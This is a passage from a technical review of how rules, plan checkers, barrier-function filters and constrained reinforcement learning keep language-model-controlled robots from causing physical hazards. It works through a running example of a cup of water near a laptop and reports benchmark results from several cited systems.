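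A formula can't refer to an object until the object is in the graph. In one trial, the user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map had no person in it at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula against approaching them. This works when a slow robot detects someone across a room. But if an arm detects a laptop only a second before reaching it, the language model may not produce a formula in time. Statements such as goto(region_2) also contain no distances, so the cup rule would need other predicates.

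### A library that grows

The other systems either use rules written before the robot starts or generate new ones for each scene. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than VIRF, describes a system that keeps a library of plain-text rules, called a Constraint Space, and adds to it while the robot is in use. Only a few rules matter for any given task, so the system has to select them.

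Searching for rules with similar wording to the task isn't reliable, because a rule about liquids and electronics resembles every task that involves a cup, including those in rooms with no electronics. The system instead learns which rules apply. A VLM describes the camera image in words, and a text encoder converts the task and description into one list of numbers and each rule into another. One small network then maps each rule to a point x, and a second uses the task and scene to choose a boundary, given by a vector w and a number b. The rule's signed distance from that boundary is

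d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

and the system selects the rule if d is positive. Unlike a margin, d depends on learned weights, so nobody can check it with a tape measure.

The researchers trained the networks on 50 scenes and tested them on 150 combinations of task and scene, using 50 new scenes. The networks chose from 93 rules. The comparison method picked the same number of rules as the networks did, but chose them by similarity of wording.

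| Selection method | Recall | Precision | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 24.32% | 26.11% | 0% |
| Learned boundary | 37.48% | 40.23% | 2.67% |

Learning helped, but the system still failed to select more than 60% of the applicable rules from the library, so those rules gave no protection. It chose exactly the right set in only four of the 150 cases.

A second VLM, the Safety Inspector, therefore examines each plan together with the image. If it rejects the plan, it rewrites the list of applicable rules and can propose new ones. On 30 unseen scenes, three versions of the inspector recovered 97.8% to 98.1% of the relevant rules missing from their input. This measure doesn't count unneeded rules that an inspector adds. The inspectors' complete corrections, each a rule list and a revised plan, matched the expected answer in only 35.3% to 67.1% of cases. The system's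 ability to find relevant rules thus seems to come mostly from a model that judges the whole scene.

The library changed during a run through 50 scenes in five groups of ten. Recall rose from zero in the first group to 46.15% in the third, then fell to 23.08% in the last. The share of scenes whose final plan a person confirmed as safe and complete was 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% across the five groups. With ten scenes per group, one scene changes that share by ten percentage points, so these figures don't establish a trend. Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute the swings to differences in scene difficulty.

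New rules enter the library after another model approves the inspector's correction, with no person involved. The update procedure only adds rules, so a mistaken one would stay. The rules are written as sentences for a planner to read, so someone would have to translate each one into predicates and choose its thresholds before a program could check it.

### Hazards without a rule

When no rule covers a hazard, a checker reports that every rule holds. An open-world reading doesn't prevent this, because it returns "unknown" only if a rule refers to the missing fact. Wu and colleagues point out that their system wouldn't flag a cat in a microwave unless it had a suitable rule. Broad categories help, since one rule against living things in microwaves covers hamsters as well as cats, but someone still has to think of the category.

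To look for gaps, they compared the hazards in their documents with those in *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that supplied their 210 tasks. *SafeAgentBench* drew on safety standards to define ten types of hazard, five to people and five to property. GPT-4 then wrote tasks using the objects and actions available in a simulator. The full benchmark has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous.

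Of the 92 document rules, 15 concern food safety and 11 concern chemicals. Wu and colleagues found neither subject properly represented in the benchmark's kitchen tasks. The poisoning category has tasks like putting a phone in the fridge or pouring wine into a bin. The simulator has no raw meat, so a robot can't spread bacteria from it to the vegetables. It also has no children, no pets, and no way to change a bottle's appearance to show that it contains bleach. Many of the document rules therefore had little chance to prevent anything in the test. The 11.0% rate of unsafe plans with these rules mainly reflects this mismatch, so it is weak evidence about how useful the documents would be in a real kitchen.

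The document rules also did not cover the throwing and breaking that dominate the benchmark. Because the two lists of kitchen hazards overlap so little, both probably miss many other hazards.

Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) screened 57 household hazards, drawn largely from a British government guide to rating hazards in homes, and kept 17. Most of the rest are harms that a tabletop arm can't cause, such as storms and theft, but some, including food stored at the wrong temperature, are missing because the simulator can't represent them. Liquid spilled on valuables or documents is on hold because there are no licensed 3D models of cash or legal papers, so the benchmark can't yet test for an arm carrying a cup of water over a passport.

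Recall figures for rules have the same limit, since they count only hazards that someone has already listed. Brunke and colleagues measured 99% recall, but only over the constraints they had thought of and could express with their three kinds of answer.

A systematic search can add to such lists. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) examines each command with a 12-cell grid adapted from two international safety standards. The grid crosses the task, the environment and the user with four categories of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. Consequential hazards include later harm, such as someone tripping over an object the robot has put down. The analysis also lists missing information and marks whether the safety decision depends on it. For the cup, the laptop should appear in the cell for physical hazards in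 the environment. An empty cell gives an engineer a reason to look again, though it doesn't prove that no hazard exists.

A new rule also needs predicates that perception can supply. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) lists three ways protection can fail, the first being that the robot adopts the wrong constraint because it missed a relevant property or relation. Even a difference in wording can disable a correct rule. Wu and colleagues warn that a VLM may describe a material with a synonym that their software can't match to the term in the rule. The graph could then contain a metal pot and the library a rule against metal in microwaves, but the checker wouldn't apply the rule to the pot.

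## Checking plans and correcting motion against the rules

Once the graph and the rules use the same terms, a program can apply the rules before and while the robot moves. A plan checker can find a hazard several steps ahead, but it treats each action as a jump from one state to the next. A safety filter checks the motion between those states, but only for the robot's next command or the next few seconds.

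### Testing a plan on a copy of the graph

A plan checker copies the scene graph and leaves the original unchanged, because the robot has not carried out the plan yet. For each action, it confirms that the action is possible, updates the copy to show the expected result, and tests the rules on the new state. The next action starts from that state.

Suppose an empty cup stands beside a sink, 1.5 m from the laptop, and someone asks the robot to bring water to the table. A language model proposes three steps: pick up the cup, fill it at the tap, and set it down with its centre at x = 0.25 m. The cup rule requires a gap of 0.15 m.

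| State | Change to the copy | Contains liquid | Gap to laptop | Cup rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | No | 1.50 m | Holds |
| Cup picked up | "Counter supports cup" becomes "gripper holds cup" | No | 1.50 m | Holds |
| Cup filled | "Contains liquid" becomes true | Yes | 1.50 m | Holds by 1.35 m |
| Cup set down | "Gripper holds cup" becomes "table supports cup", and the cup's position becomes x = 0.25 m | Yes | 0.11 m | Broken by 0.04 m |

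Testing the last step on the original graph would give the wrong answer, because the cup is empty in that graph. If the planner moves the cup's destination to x = 0.20 m, the gap becomes 0.16 m and the plan passes the check with one centimetre to spare.

The result depends on how accurately the software describes each action. If the description of "fill" doesn't change the cup's contents, the checker approves the original plan. If the last step only says "put the cup on the table", the checker has no position from which to calculate a gap. The arm may also put the cup down 2 cm from the planned spot, which would break the rule even though the plan passed. All four states would also look the same if the arm carried the full cup over the keyboard on its way to the table.

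### Blocking actions and explaining why

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues describe an early checker for plans written by language models. A person states the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into linear temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. Software then combines the formulas into an automaton, like the three-state one for carrying a cup to the sink. Before each action, the checker works out which state the action would lead to and blocks it if the robot could no longer satisfy the constraints from there. GPT-4 then explains the problem so that the planner can try again. A rule that the robot must close any fridge it opens therefore allows an open fridge during the plan but not at the end.

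The researchers tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each, and then on Spot, a four-legged robot, in two tasks with up to ten constraints. The simulator figures below come from the tests that involved handling objects.

| Method | Simulator: task done | Simulator: no violation | Spot: task done | Spot: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the constraints | 94% | 30% | – | – |
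| Expert-worded constraints in the prompt | 96% | 62% | 98% | 34% |
| Checker with unverified formulas | 88% | 94% | – | – |
| Checker with expert-verified formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

On Spot, the planner with constraints in its prompt broke at least one constraint in every run that had more than five. The checker doesn't get worse as constraints are added, since the automaton tests every formula every time. But it enforces a mistranslated formula just as strictly as a correct one, which explains why scores were lower without expert review. The 100% figures also depend on correct facts. The simulator supplied the true state of every object, and the Spot tests assumed that the formulas were right and that nothing failed mechanically.

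In *VeriGraph*, Ekpo, Levy and colleagues (2024) tested a checker on graphs that a model had built from images. Their graphs record which objects are in or on others, so moving an object deletes one edge and adds another. The checker blocks the move if something is resting on the object. This rule would stop a robot from pulling a book out from under a glass, but not from putting a cup next to a laptop, because the rules test whether an action is possible, not whether it is dangerous.

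With the checker, success rose from 35% to 65% on stacking blocks and from 67% to 86% on arranging blocks to match a picture. On tasks described in words, it fell from 73% to 65%. Ekpo and colleagues attribute the drop partly to errors in the graphs. GPT-4V, which built them, got every node and edge right in all the block scenes but in only 65% of the kitchen scenes. When the researchers supplied correct graphs, the planner with the checker succeeded in nearly all cases. In one comparison, success also rose from 20% to 85% when the system stopped after three failed attempts in a row instead of two.

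### VIRF's three answers

VIRF, a system by Wu and colleagues, checks a plan for hazards and classifies it as safe, unsafe or unknown. The robot may carry out a safe plan. If the plan is unsafe, the planner receives a report and has to revise the plan or abandon the task. If the answer is unknown, the system asks the user and checks again. It rejects the task after a fixed number of rounds without a safe plan.

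The report lists the step that failed, the rule it broke and the smallest set of facts that explains the violation. For the cup, those facts would be that the cup contains liquid, the laptop is electronic and the two are near each other. A template turns the facts into plain English and adds a possible correction.

One of the researchers' examples is a seven-step plan to heat a pot in a microwave. The first six steps pass, including putting the pot inside and closing the door. The seventh, switching on the microwave, breaks the rule against metal in a running microwave. The scene graph doesn't record what the pot is made of, so the reasoner infers it from a general statement in the rules that pots are metal. In another version of the task, the planner responded to the reported violation by pouring soup into a glass bowl.

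VIRF takes one to two seconds to check one step. It works out the successive states first and then tests them in parallel, which takes about three seconds for a typical plan. But the benchmark results give an average of 25.5 seconds, which probably includes the planner's own time, because planners without a checker took 11 to 17 seconds.

Wu and colleagues compared VIRF with other methods on 210 kitchen tasks adapted from SafeAgentBench. All the planners in this table used Gemini 2.5.

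| Method | Plans with an unsafe action | Goals met | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Committee, in which a second model criticises the plan | 7.6% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Planner given all the rules as text | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, given all the rules as text | 1.2% | 67.0% | 22.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with one VIRF report after a failure | 0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |
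| VIRF's checker, but with no explanation | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Full VIRF | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The last two rows use the same checker and differ only in whether the feedback includes an explanation. Without an explanation, the planner often gave up on tasks that had a safe solution. With an explanation, the share of goals it met was 14 percentage points higher, and it needed an average of 1.1 rounds of correction.

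Most of the reduction in unsafe plans seems to come from having the rules at all. Giving them to the planner as text cut the rate from 11.9% to 0.9%, and the remaining difference from VIRF is about two plans if all 210 tasks are counted. The comparison also favours VIRF because it used scene graphs that a person had corrected, which the committee and the step-by-step planner with rules didn't have.

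The planner that received a single report performed almost as well as the full system, but the researchers gave it a report for every task it had failed, including safe tasks it had wrongly refused. A robot in a home wouldn't get reports on those refusals, because nobody there would have an answer key to identify them.

VIRF's 0% holds only if perception is correct, and its own pipeline's perception wasn't. The researchers had also revised the benchmark by removing or repairing impossible tasks, adding hints about objects hidden in cupboards and fridges, and relabelling some tasks, such as microwaving a whole potato, as unsafe. Scores on the original SafeAgentBench therefore aren't directly comparable.

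Even with corrected graphs, the checker doesn't guarantee that every plan is safe. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker planner, Qwen-72B, 1.3% of the final plans contained an unsafe action. The checker had approved those plans, so either the rules didn't cover the hazard or the simulated actions left out something important. The smaller Qwen-7B had no unsafe plans with VIRF, but it refused 97.9% of the safe tasks and met no goals.

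### Unknown facts and scenes that are already unsafe

Wu and colleagues gave VIRF scene graphs with contradictory or unknown facts, and also one that lacked the knife the robot needed to slice a tomato. VIRF again avoided a hazardous plan when the knife was missing.

The missing knife is easier to catch than a missing laptop. A plan to slice a tomato refers to the knife, so the checker can detect that something is wrong. But every step of a plan to put a cup on a table still looks possible without the laptop, because the plan doesn't refer to it.

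The "unknown" answer also seems to depend partly on rules written to produce it. One of VIRF's rules applies when a running microwave contains an object of unknown material. For the cup, an engineer might need a similar rule for a container with unknown contents near an electronic device. Without one, the reasoner may find no object that fits its definition of a hazard and let the plan pass.

Checking is also difficult when the scene breaks a rule before the robot does anything. In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues used a generated picture of a dirty sink with bottles of ammonia and bleach beside it, and told the robot to clean the sink with the available cleaners. The planner alone proposed pouring from both bottles. VIRF refused the task, which is much safer. But the rule forbids ammonia near bleach, and the bottles were already close together. Unless the checker makes an exception,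 it could also reject a plan to separate them.

The same thing could happen with a glass of water 0.05 m from the laptop. Picking it up is the first step towards making the scene safe, but the glass is still too close immediately afterwards. A checker could handle this by comparing each pair's margin with its value at the start, then rejecting actions that make a violation worse and allowing those that reduce it.

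### Keeping a moving cup out of a region

Even a correct plan check does not cover the path between steps. The safety filter of Brunke and colleagues tests every command sent to the arm, whether from a person or a learned policy. The filter first needs a region that the gripper must not enter while holding the cup.

For the relation "above", the software takes the laptop's 3D points and adds a copy of them higher than the arm can reach. It then fits a superquadric around both sets. This is a smooth shape that can range from an ellipsoid to something close to a box:

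g(x, y, z) = (|x/a|^(2/ε₂) + |y/b|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/c|^(2/ε₁)

The coordinates are measured from the centre of the shape, a, b and c set its size, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how rounded it is. The value of g is below 1 inside the shape, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside. For an open laptop, the software can fit separate shapes to the keyboard and the screen.

The filter subtracts 1 to get a barrier function:

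h = g − 1

The gripper is outside the region when h is positive. To keep it there, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The gripper can approach quickly from far away, but has to slow down near the boundary. Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² for ordinary motion in one demonstration. If h falls as fast as this allows, then dh/dt = −h², and the solution is

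h(t) = h₀ / (1 + h₀t)

This approaches zero but never reaches it, so a gripper that starts outside the region stays outside, provided the arm follows its commands and the region is in the right place. For motion near sensitive objects, the researchers used h²/4, which makes the arm slow earlier.

The robot's command u is a list of seven joint speeds. A matrix J, which depends on the arm's current pose, converts them into the gripper's velocity, so dh/dt = ∇h · Ju. The filter then solves this problem:

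minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² subject to ∇h · Ju ≥ −α(h)

In words, it looks for the allowed command closest to the received command, u_cmd. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared quantity under linear limits, and a computer can solve it many times a second. The full version adds limits of the same kind for collisions with the surroundings, collisions between parts of the arm, and each joint's range and speed.

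### One step with the cup

Let the laptop cover x = 0.40 to 0.62 m, so its centre is at 0.51 m. The forbidden region needs a half-width of 0.15 m, made up of half the laptop's depth (0.11 m) and the cup's radius (0.04 m). If the cup moves along the middle of the region and ε₁ is 1, the barrier function reduces to

h = ((x − 0.51) / 0.15)² − 1

With the cup at x = 0.25 m, h is 2.00, and it falls by 23.1 for each metre the cup moves towards the laptop. A command of 0.10 m/s would therefore make h fall by 2.31 per second. The ordinary limit on this rate is h² = 4.02 (calculated from the unrounded h), so the filter passes the command unchanged. The cautious limit is a quarter of that, 1.00, so the filter reduces the speed to 1.00/23.1 = 0.043 m/s.

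If the command also includes a sideways speed of 0.05 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged, because moving sideways doesn't change h at this point. The filtered command is 0.043 m/s towards the laptop and 0.05 m/s sideways. The real filter minimises the change in joint speeds, so its correction could differ slightly.

Repeating the calculation closer to the laptop shows how the limit tightens:

| Cup centre | Gap to laptop's edge | h | Top speed, ordinary | Top speed, cautious |
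|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.11 m | 2.00 | 17.4 cm/s | 4.3 cm/s |
| 0.31 m | 0.05 m | 0.78 | 3.4 cm/s | 0.9 cm/s |
| 0.34 m | 0.02 m | 0.28 | 0.5 cm/s | 0.1 cm/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 m | 0 | 0 cm/s | 0 cm/s |

This region keeps the cup from moving over the laptop but doesn't enforce the 0.15 m gap in the cup rule. Enforcing the gap would require a half-width of 0.30 m, and the cup at x = 0.25 m would already be inside the region, with h = −0.25. The guarantee only covers a gripper that starts outside the region. An engineer would have to choose an α that is negative when h is negative, so that the filter moves the cup away.

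Tilting the cup can also spill water, so the filter penalizes rotating the gripper. It doesn't set a firm limit on rotation, because that could leave the arm with no allowed command. With a cup of water, the penalty lowered the median rotation speed by about 75% compared with a dry sponge. This makes a spill less likely but doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright.

### What the arm's zero violations measured

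Brunke and colleagues tested eight combinations of scene and held object on a real arm. A person steered five trajectories for each combination, giving 40 trajectories per method. For five of the combinations, the table shows the average share of time steps in which the arm broke at least one constraint.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collisions only | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
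| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers counted violations against their own system's constraints and map, so the zeros show that the filter can enforce the constraints it receives. That is a useful result on a real arm, but it doesn't show that the constraints were complete. If GPT-4o had omitted a hazard, the arm could have moved into it without adding to the count. If the map had placed the laptop 5 cm too far away, the filter and the scoring would have shared the error.

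The last row may be an example. The collision-only filter scored 0% there, probably because the language model generated no spatial constraint for water near balloons and paper towels. Someone who wanted to keep the paper towels dry would have scored that trial differently. A more independent test would have people write the constraints and measure the objects' positions separately.

The scenes were also static, apart from whatever the arm was holding. The software built each map beforehand from about 50 to 200 images, and the researchers assumed that it knew the exact shapes of the robot and the held object. If someone pushed the laptop towards the cup after mapping, the filter would keep protecting the laptop's old position.

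The filter didn't appear to slow people down. In a user study on moving a bottle, participants completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and were in violation 0% of the time, compared with 120 tasks an hour and 5% of the time without it. In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped an arm controlled by learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

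A newer design, *CSF* (2026), applies a similar correction earlier, while a model is still generating the motion, and does not require retraining the model. It uses the rules and the scene to choose which constraints apply. At each stage, it limits how far a constraint's margin can fall or, if the margin is negative, requires it to improve. For example, with a rate of 0.5, a draft motion's margin of −0.04 must rise to at least −0.02.

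### Filters that look a few seconds ahead

A barrier function needs a smooth formula for every region. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) instead uses simulation in a filter for mobile robots that take safety instructions in ordinary language. GPT-4o converts each instruction into a short form with fields for the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. In a test with 60 requests, it filled in the form correctly for 52 and asked for clarification on the other eight.

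A perception module then finds the object and adds it to a map. At each control step, the filter simulates 50 possible sequences of commands, improves on the best one and samples again. It scores each sequence by its lowest margin along the way:

V = the largest value, over all sequences, of the smallest margin at any step

The simplest version of the filter lets the robot follow its normal command if the predicted margin stays above 0.25, and otherwise switches to the safest sequence it has found. This version takes about 2 milliseconds. A smoother version, which looks for a safe command close to the original, takes about 10 milliseconds.

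Simulation makes it easy to combine different kinds of rule. "Be careful near the stairs" can mean that the robot must be either far away or moving slowly. Only one of these conditions has to hold, so the filter uses the larger of the two margins. The same approach would let an arm pass close to the laptop if it moved the cup slowly enough. But the method has no formal guarantee, because it samples only some of the possible motions and simulates them only a short way ahead. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters less for a slow wheeled robot, which can usually stop within a few steps. It would matter more for an arm carrying water, which can spill if the arm stops suddenly.

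Each instruction was tested five times in simulation, with perfect knowledge of the robot's position and no sensor noise. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without breaking a rule.

| Type of instruction | Runs | No rule about objects broken | Success | Success with collision filter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go under an object | 25 | 100% | 92% | 52% |
| Keep a set distance | 10 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
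| Slow down near something | 30 | 93% | 90% | 10% |
| Several rules together | 15 | 93% | 73% | 20% |
| Vague advice, such as "be careful" | 10 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

In most failures with the full filter, the robot stayed safe but ran out of time. With vague advice, this happened in four of ten runs. In two of them, perception had made the forbidden area too large, and in the other two, the filter kept overriding the planner even though a route existed. The group also ran the system on a small wheeled robot in a cluttered office, where it obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk.

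*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces this chain of separate modules with one learned filter. It converts the instruction into a vector that adjusts the filter directly, so it needs no new planning or training for each constraint. But it doesn't state the constraint separately, so no one can read off the object and the required distance.

### Tracing failures to rules, perception or control

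In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) tested which part of such a chain fails. Their system, CORE, works without a prepared map of the building or list of rules for it. A vision-language model generates predicates from the camera image, such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign) or BETWEEN(cones). Other software locates those objects and marks safe and unsafe areas on a floor grid with 20 cm cells. The barrier function is the distance to the edge of the safe area, positive inside and negative outside. A quadratic program corrects the robot's speed.

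The researchers chose the hazards in advance, so the test could show whether a rule was missing. Half the tasks led the robot towards a hazard, such as an area closed off by cones, and the rest were safe. CORE succeeded in 57 of 60 simulated runs. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the building prevented 16.6% of the unsafe outcomes, and collision avoidance alone prevented none.

Of CORE's three failures, two came from missing rules and one from marking an obstacle where there was none. On a real Spot robot, 26 of 30 runs succeeded. One of the four failures came from an overly strict rule, and the other three from errors in detecting or locating objects. No run in either test failed because the controller didn't enforce a correct rule in the correct place.

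A correct rule can also come too late. The vision-language model took an average of 4.1 seconds per image, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 2 m in that time. In the two simulated runs with missing rules, the model identified the hazard in later images, but too late to keep the robot out of it.

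## Turning rule violations into training costs

An engineer can train a policy to break the rules less often, instead of correcting its commands while the robot moves. The robot attempts a task many times, usually in simulation. Software assigns a reward for progress and a cost for violations, and an algorithm adjusts the policy after each batch of attempts.

### A budget and a penalty that adapts

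Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, d is the budget, and E is the average over many attempts. γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps a little less weight. The examples below omit it.

A common method trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ changes after each batch of attempts:

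λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the average total cost in the latest batch, and α is a step size. The penalty for violations grows as λ rises, which happens when the policy exceeds the budget, and λ falls when the policy stays under it. The maximum keeps λ from going below zero, because a negative λ would reward violations.

Suppose an arm can carry the cup along a shortcut close to the laptop, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, or take a detour, for a reward of 9 and no cost. With λ = 0.05, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so training favours it. With λ = 0.2, the shortcut is worth only 10 − 2 = 8, so training favours the detour.

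The budget limits only the average cost. With d = 2, a policy could take the shortcut in one attempt out of five. Its average cost would be exactly 2, and its average reward would be 9.2, higher than if it always took the detour. A budget of zero would rule this out, but λ could then never fall, because costs are never negative.

The alternative is a fixed penalty, for which an engineer has to guess the right λ. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the adaptive multiplier gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same cost limit. The advantage was less clear in *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a VLA inside a learned video simulator. On one task, the adaptive version finished without a collision in 48% of attempts, against 46% for a fixed multiplier, but its overall completion rate was lower, at 60% against 68%.

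### What each cost shape encourages

Software can assign a cost of 1 to every step in which the cup is too close to the laptop. It can also use the depth of the violation as the cost. The depth is max(−margin, 0), where the margin is the actual gap minus the required gap. If the gap is 0.11 m and the required gap is 0.15 m, the depth is 0.04 m. A third option is to assign one cost per attempt, based on the greatest depth.

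| Motion | 1 per step | Depth, summed | Deepest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at a gap of 0.11 m | 10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 2 steps at a gap of 0.01 m | 2 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 20 steps at a gap of 0.14 m | 20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The yes-or-no cost is lower for the second motion, in which the cup almost touches the laptop. Summed depth is slightly lower for the long, shallow intrusion. If the deep approach took one step instead of two, its summed depth would be 0.14, and it would have the lower cost by this measure too. The deepest-point cost ranks the motions by how close the cup gets, but once the cup has been 4 cm too close, staying there adds nothing to the cost.

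Both summed costs also reward speed. If 30 cm of the route lies inside the forbidden zone and the software takes ten steps a second, a cup moving at 10 cm/s spends 30 steps there. At 30 cm/s it spends 10 steps, so the cost falls by two-thirds even though the water is more likely to spill.

The budget has to suit how the cost is calculated. A budget of 2 allows two violating steps under the yes-or-no cost, but 50 steps at a depth of 4 cm when the cost is depth summed in metres.

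Some kinds of violation also last longer than others. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two simulated benchmarks. In attempts that broke a force limit, the longest continuous violation typically lasted one step in one benchmark and four in the other. When a robot tilted a held object too far, the tilt typically lasted 24 to 57 steps. At a cost of 1 per step, tilting a cup too far would therefore count for many times as much as a hard blow.

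When the limit is 200 newtons, a yes-or-no cost also penalizes contacts of 201 and 500 newtons equally. Fan and colleagues instead divide how far a value is past its limit by the distance from the limit to a "severe" level, and cap the result at 1. With a severe level of 400 newtons, the two contacts score 0.005 and 1. A held object tilted by 20° scores 0.33, because the limit is 15° and the severe level is 30°. This puts newtons and degrees on one scale, though equal scores don't mean equal harm. Fan and colleagues use the score to evaluate policies, but a training cost could use the same calculation.

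Some evidence suggests that graded signals help training. Tayal and Nambi compared graded safety scores from a VLM with a yes-or-no collision signal on four sets of tasks. The graded scores led to more violation-free successes in three sets, including 45% against 25% for an arm reaching past an obstacle. However, the yes-or-no signal led to lower costs in two sets, including the reaching tasks (1.20 against 3.50), and to more successes in a fetching task. The two signals also came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

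### Combining pairs and steps

A scene can contain several violations at once, such as a cup 4 cm too close to the laptop and a glass that someone left 10 cm too close. Adding the violations in metres gives a cost of 0.14 per step. Taking the largest gives 0.10, which depends only on the glass, so the policy would get no training signal for moving its own cup to a safe distance.

The sum has a different problem. The glass adds 0.10 at every step, whatever the arm does with the cup. Over 100 steps this adds up to a cost of 10, which the policy can reduce only by moving the glass or finishing sooner. A training cost can avoid this as a plan checker does, by comparing each pair's margin with its starting value.

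Costs also have to be combined over time. *SafeDojo* averages the 16 highest per-step predicted probabilities of contact, a compromise between a sum and a maximum, and sets a budget of 0.2 for that average. Three steps of certain contact, with no risk at any other step, give 3/16 = 0.19, so a policy could meet the budget while touching an obstacle in three steps of every attempt. The trained policy's average was 0.101. According to the paper, meeting this budget doesn't establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment.

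Tayal and Nambi train with a value V like the one in Feng and colleagues' filter, which is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. V can reveal a problem before a violation occurs. Suppose the cup is 0.16 m from the laptop and moving towards it at 0.30 m/s, and the arm can slow it by at most 1 m/s². The current margin above the 0.15 m minimum is +0.01 m, so an ordinary cost would be zero. But the cup needs 0.30²/(2 × 1) = 0.045 m to stop, which reduces the gap to 0.115 m, so V is −0.035 m.

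A neural network learns to estimate this value during training, with future margins discounted. The policy trains only on reward where the estimate is safely positive, and only on getting back to safety everywhere else. On one navigation task, the policy trained this way succeeded without violations 54% of the time, compared with 33% when the same network supplied an ordinary penalty.

### Predicates with a slope

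A yes-or-no cost is flat on each side of the boundary. Moving the cup from 0.11 m to 0.12 m leaves the cost at 1, so the cost contains no information about which direction is safer. Squaring the depth gives a smooth alternative:

cost = max(0, 0.15 − gap)²

At 0.11 m the cost is 0.0016, and it falls at a rate of 0.08 per metre as the cup moves away. At 0.14 m the rate is 0.02, so the incentive to move the cup farther away weakens near the boundary. Software that improves a planned motion by calculating how each small change affects the cost needs this slope, but many reinforcement learning algorithms don't, because they compare the costs of sampled attempts.

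Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FORGE-Tree*, use smooth predicates on a scene graph that a detector and a VLM build from images. Their formula for "A is on top of B" is

φ = [max(0, δ − horizontal distance)]² + [max(0, h − height of A above B)]²

The second term is zero when A is at least h higher than B. The first should be zero when A is roughly centred over B, but as printed it penalises that position. With δ = 0.05 m, a cup directly over a saucer gets a penalty of 0.0025, while a cup 10 cm to the side gets none. Reversing the subtraction would correct this.

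The paper then converts φ into a satisfaction score, σ(−γφ), where σ is the logistic function and γ is a positive scaling factor. The score should range from 0 to 1, but it can't exceed 0.5 because φ is never negative. These may be printing errors that aren't in the code.

FORGE-Tree uses such predicates for planning while the robot runs, not as safety costs in training. It uses them to choose which part of a proposed motion to revise and, together with collision penalties, to score the result. Adding FORGE-Tree to OpenVLA, an existing VLA, raised average task success on a simulated benchmark from 76.5% to 89.9%. Huang and colleagues list scene graph errors among the main causes of failure.

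### SafeVLA's costs from the simulator

Zhang and colleagues trained a mobile robot with an arm in simulated homes, using five kinds of safety predicate. A violation adds a cost of 1. If the violation consists of a sequence of events, the charge falls on its last step. The simulator supplies the facts:

| Predicate | When the software charges a cost |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides where few of the surrounding points on the map are reachable |
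| Blind spot | The robot hits an object that is out of view but was recently visible |
| Fragile collection | An object in a dense cluster changes state and the software detects contact |
| Critical point | An unstable object changes state |
| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches an object on a list of hazards |

The test for unstable objects depends on a simulator. The software gives every object a tiny push, runs the physics for a few frames, marks any that move too far, and then puts everything back. A real robot can't test a knife on the edge of a table this way.

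The next table compares the result with two versions of an earlier training method. One used only the task reward, and the other subtracted the safety costs from that reward. Cost is the average total per attempt.

| Task | Reward only: success, cost | Costs subtracted: success, cost | SafeVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.36 | 75.0%, 4.76 | 86.5%, 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.08 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 92.8%, 0.37 |
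| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.36 | 45.0%, 18.19 | 63.7%, 8.08 |

SafeVLA's headline cost reduction of 83.58% is for the three tasks combined. The reduction was at least 81% in each task, and success didn't fall. But the cost limit was set at 20% of the reward-only policy's cost, which is roughly nine violations per attempt in the hardest task. A policy that stays within this limit improves on the reward-only policy but isn't necessarily safe. The paper gives the final cost for the hardest task as 8.08 in one table and 8.98 in another.

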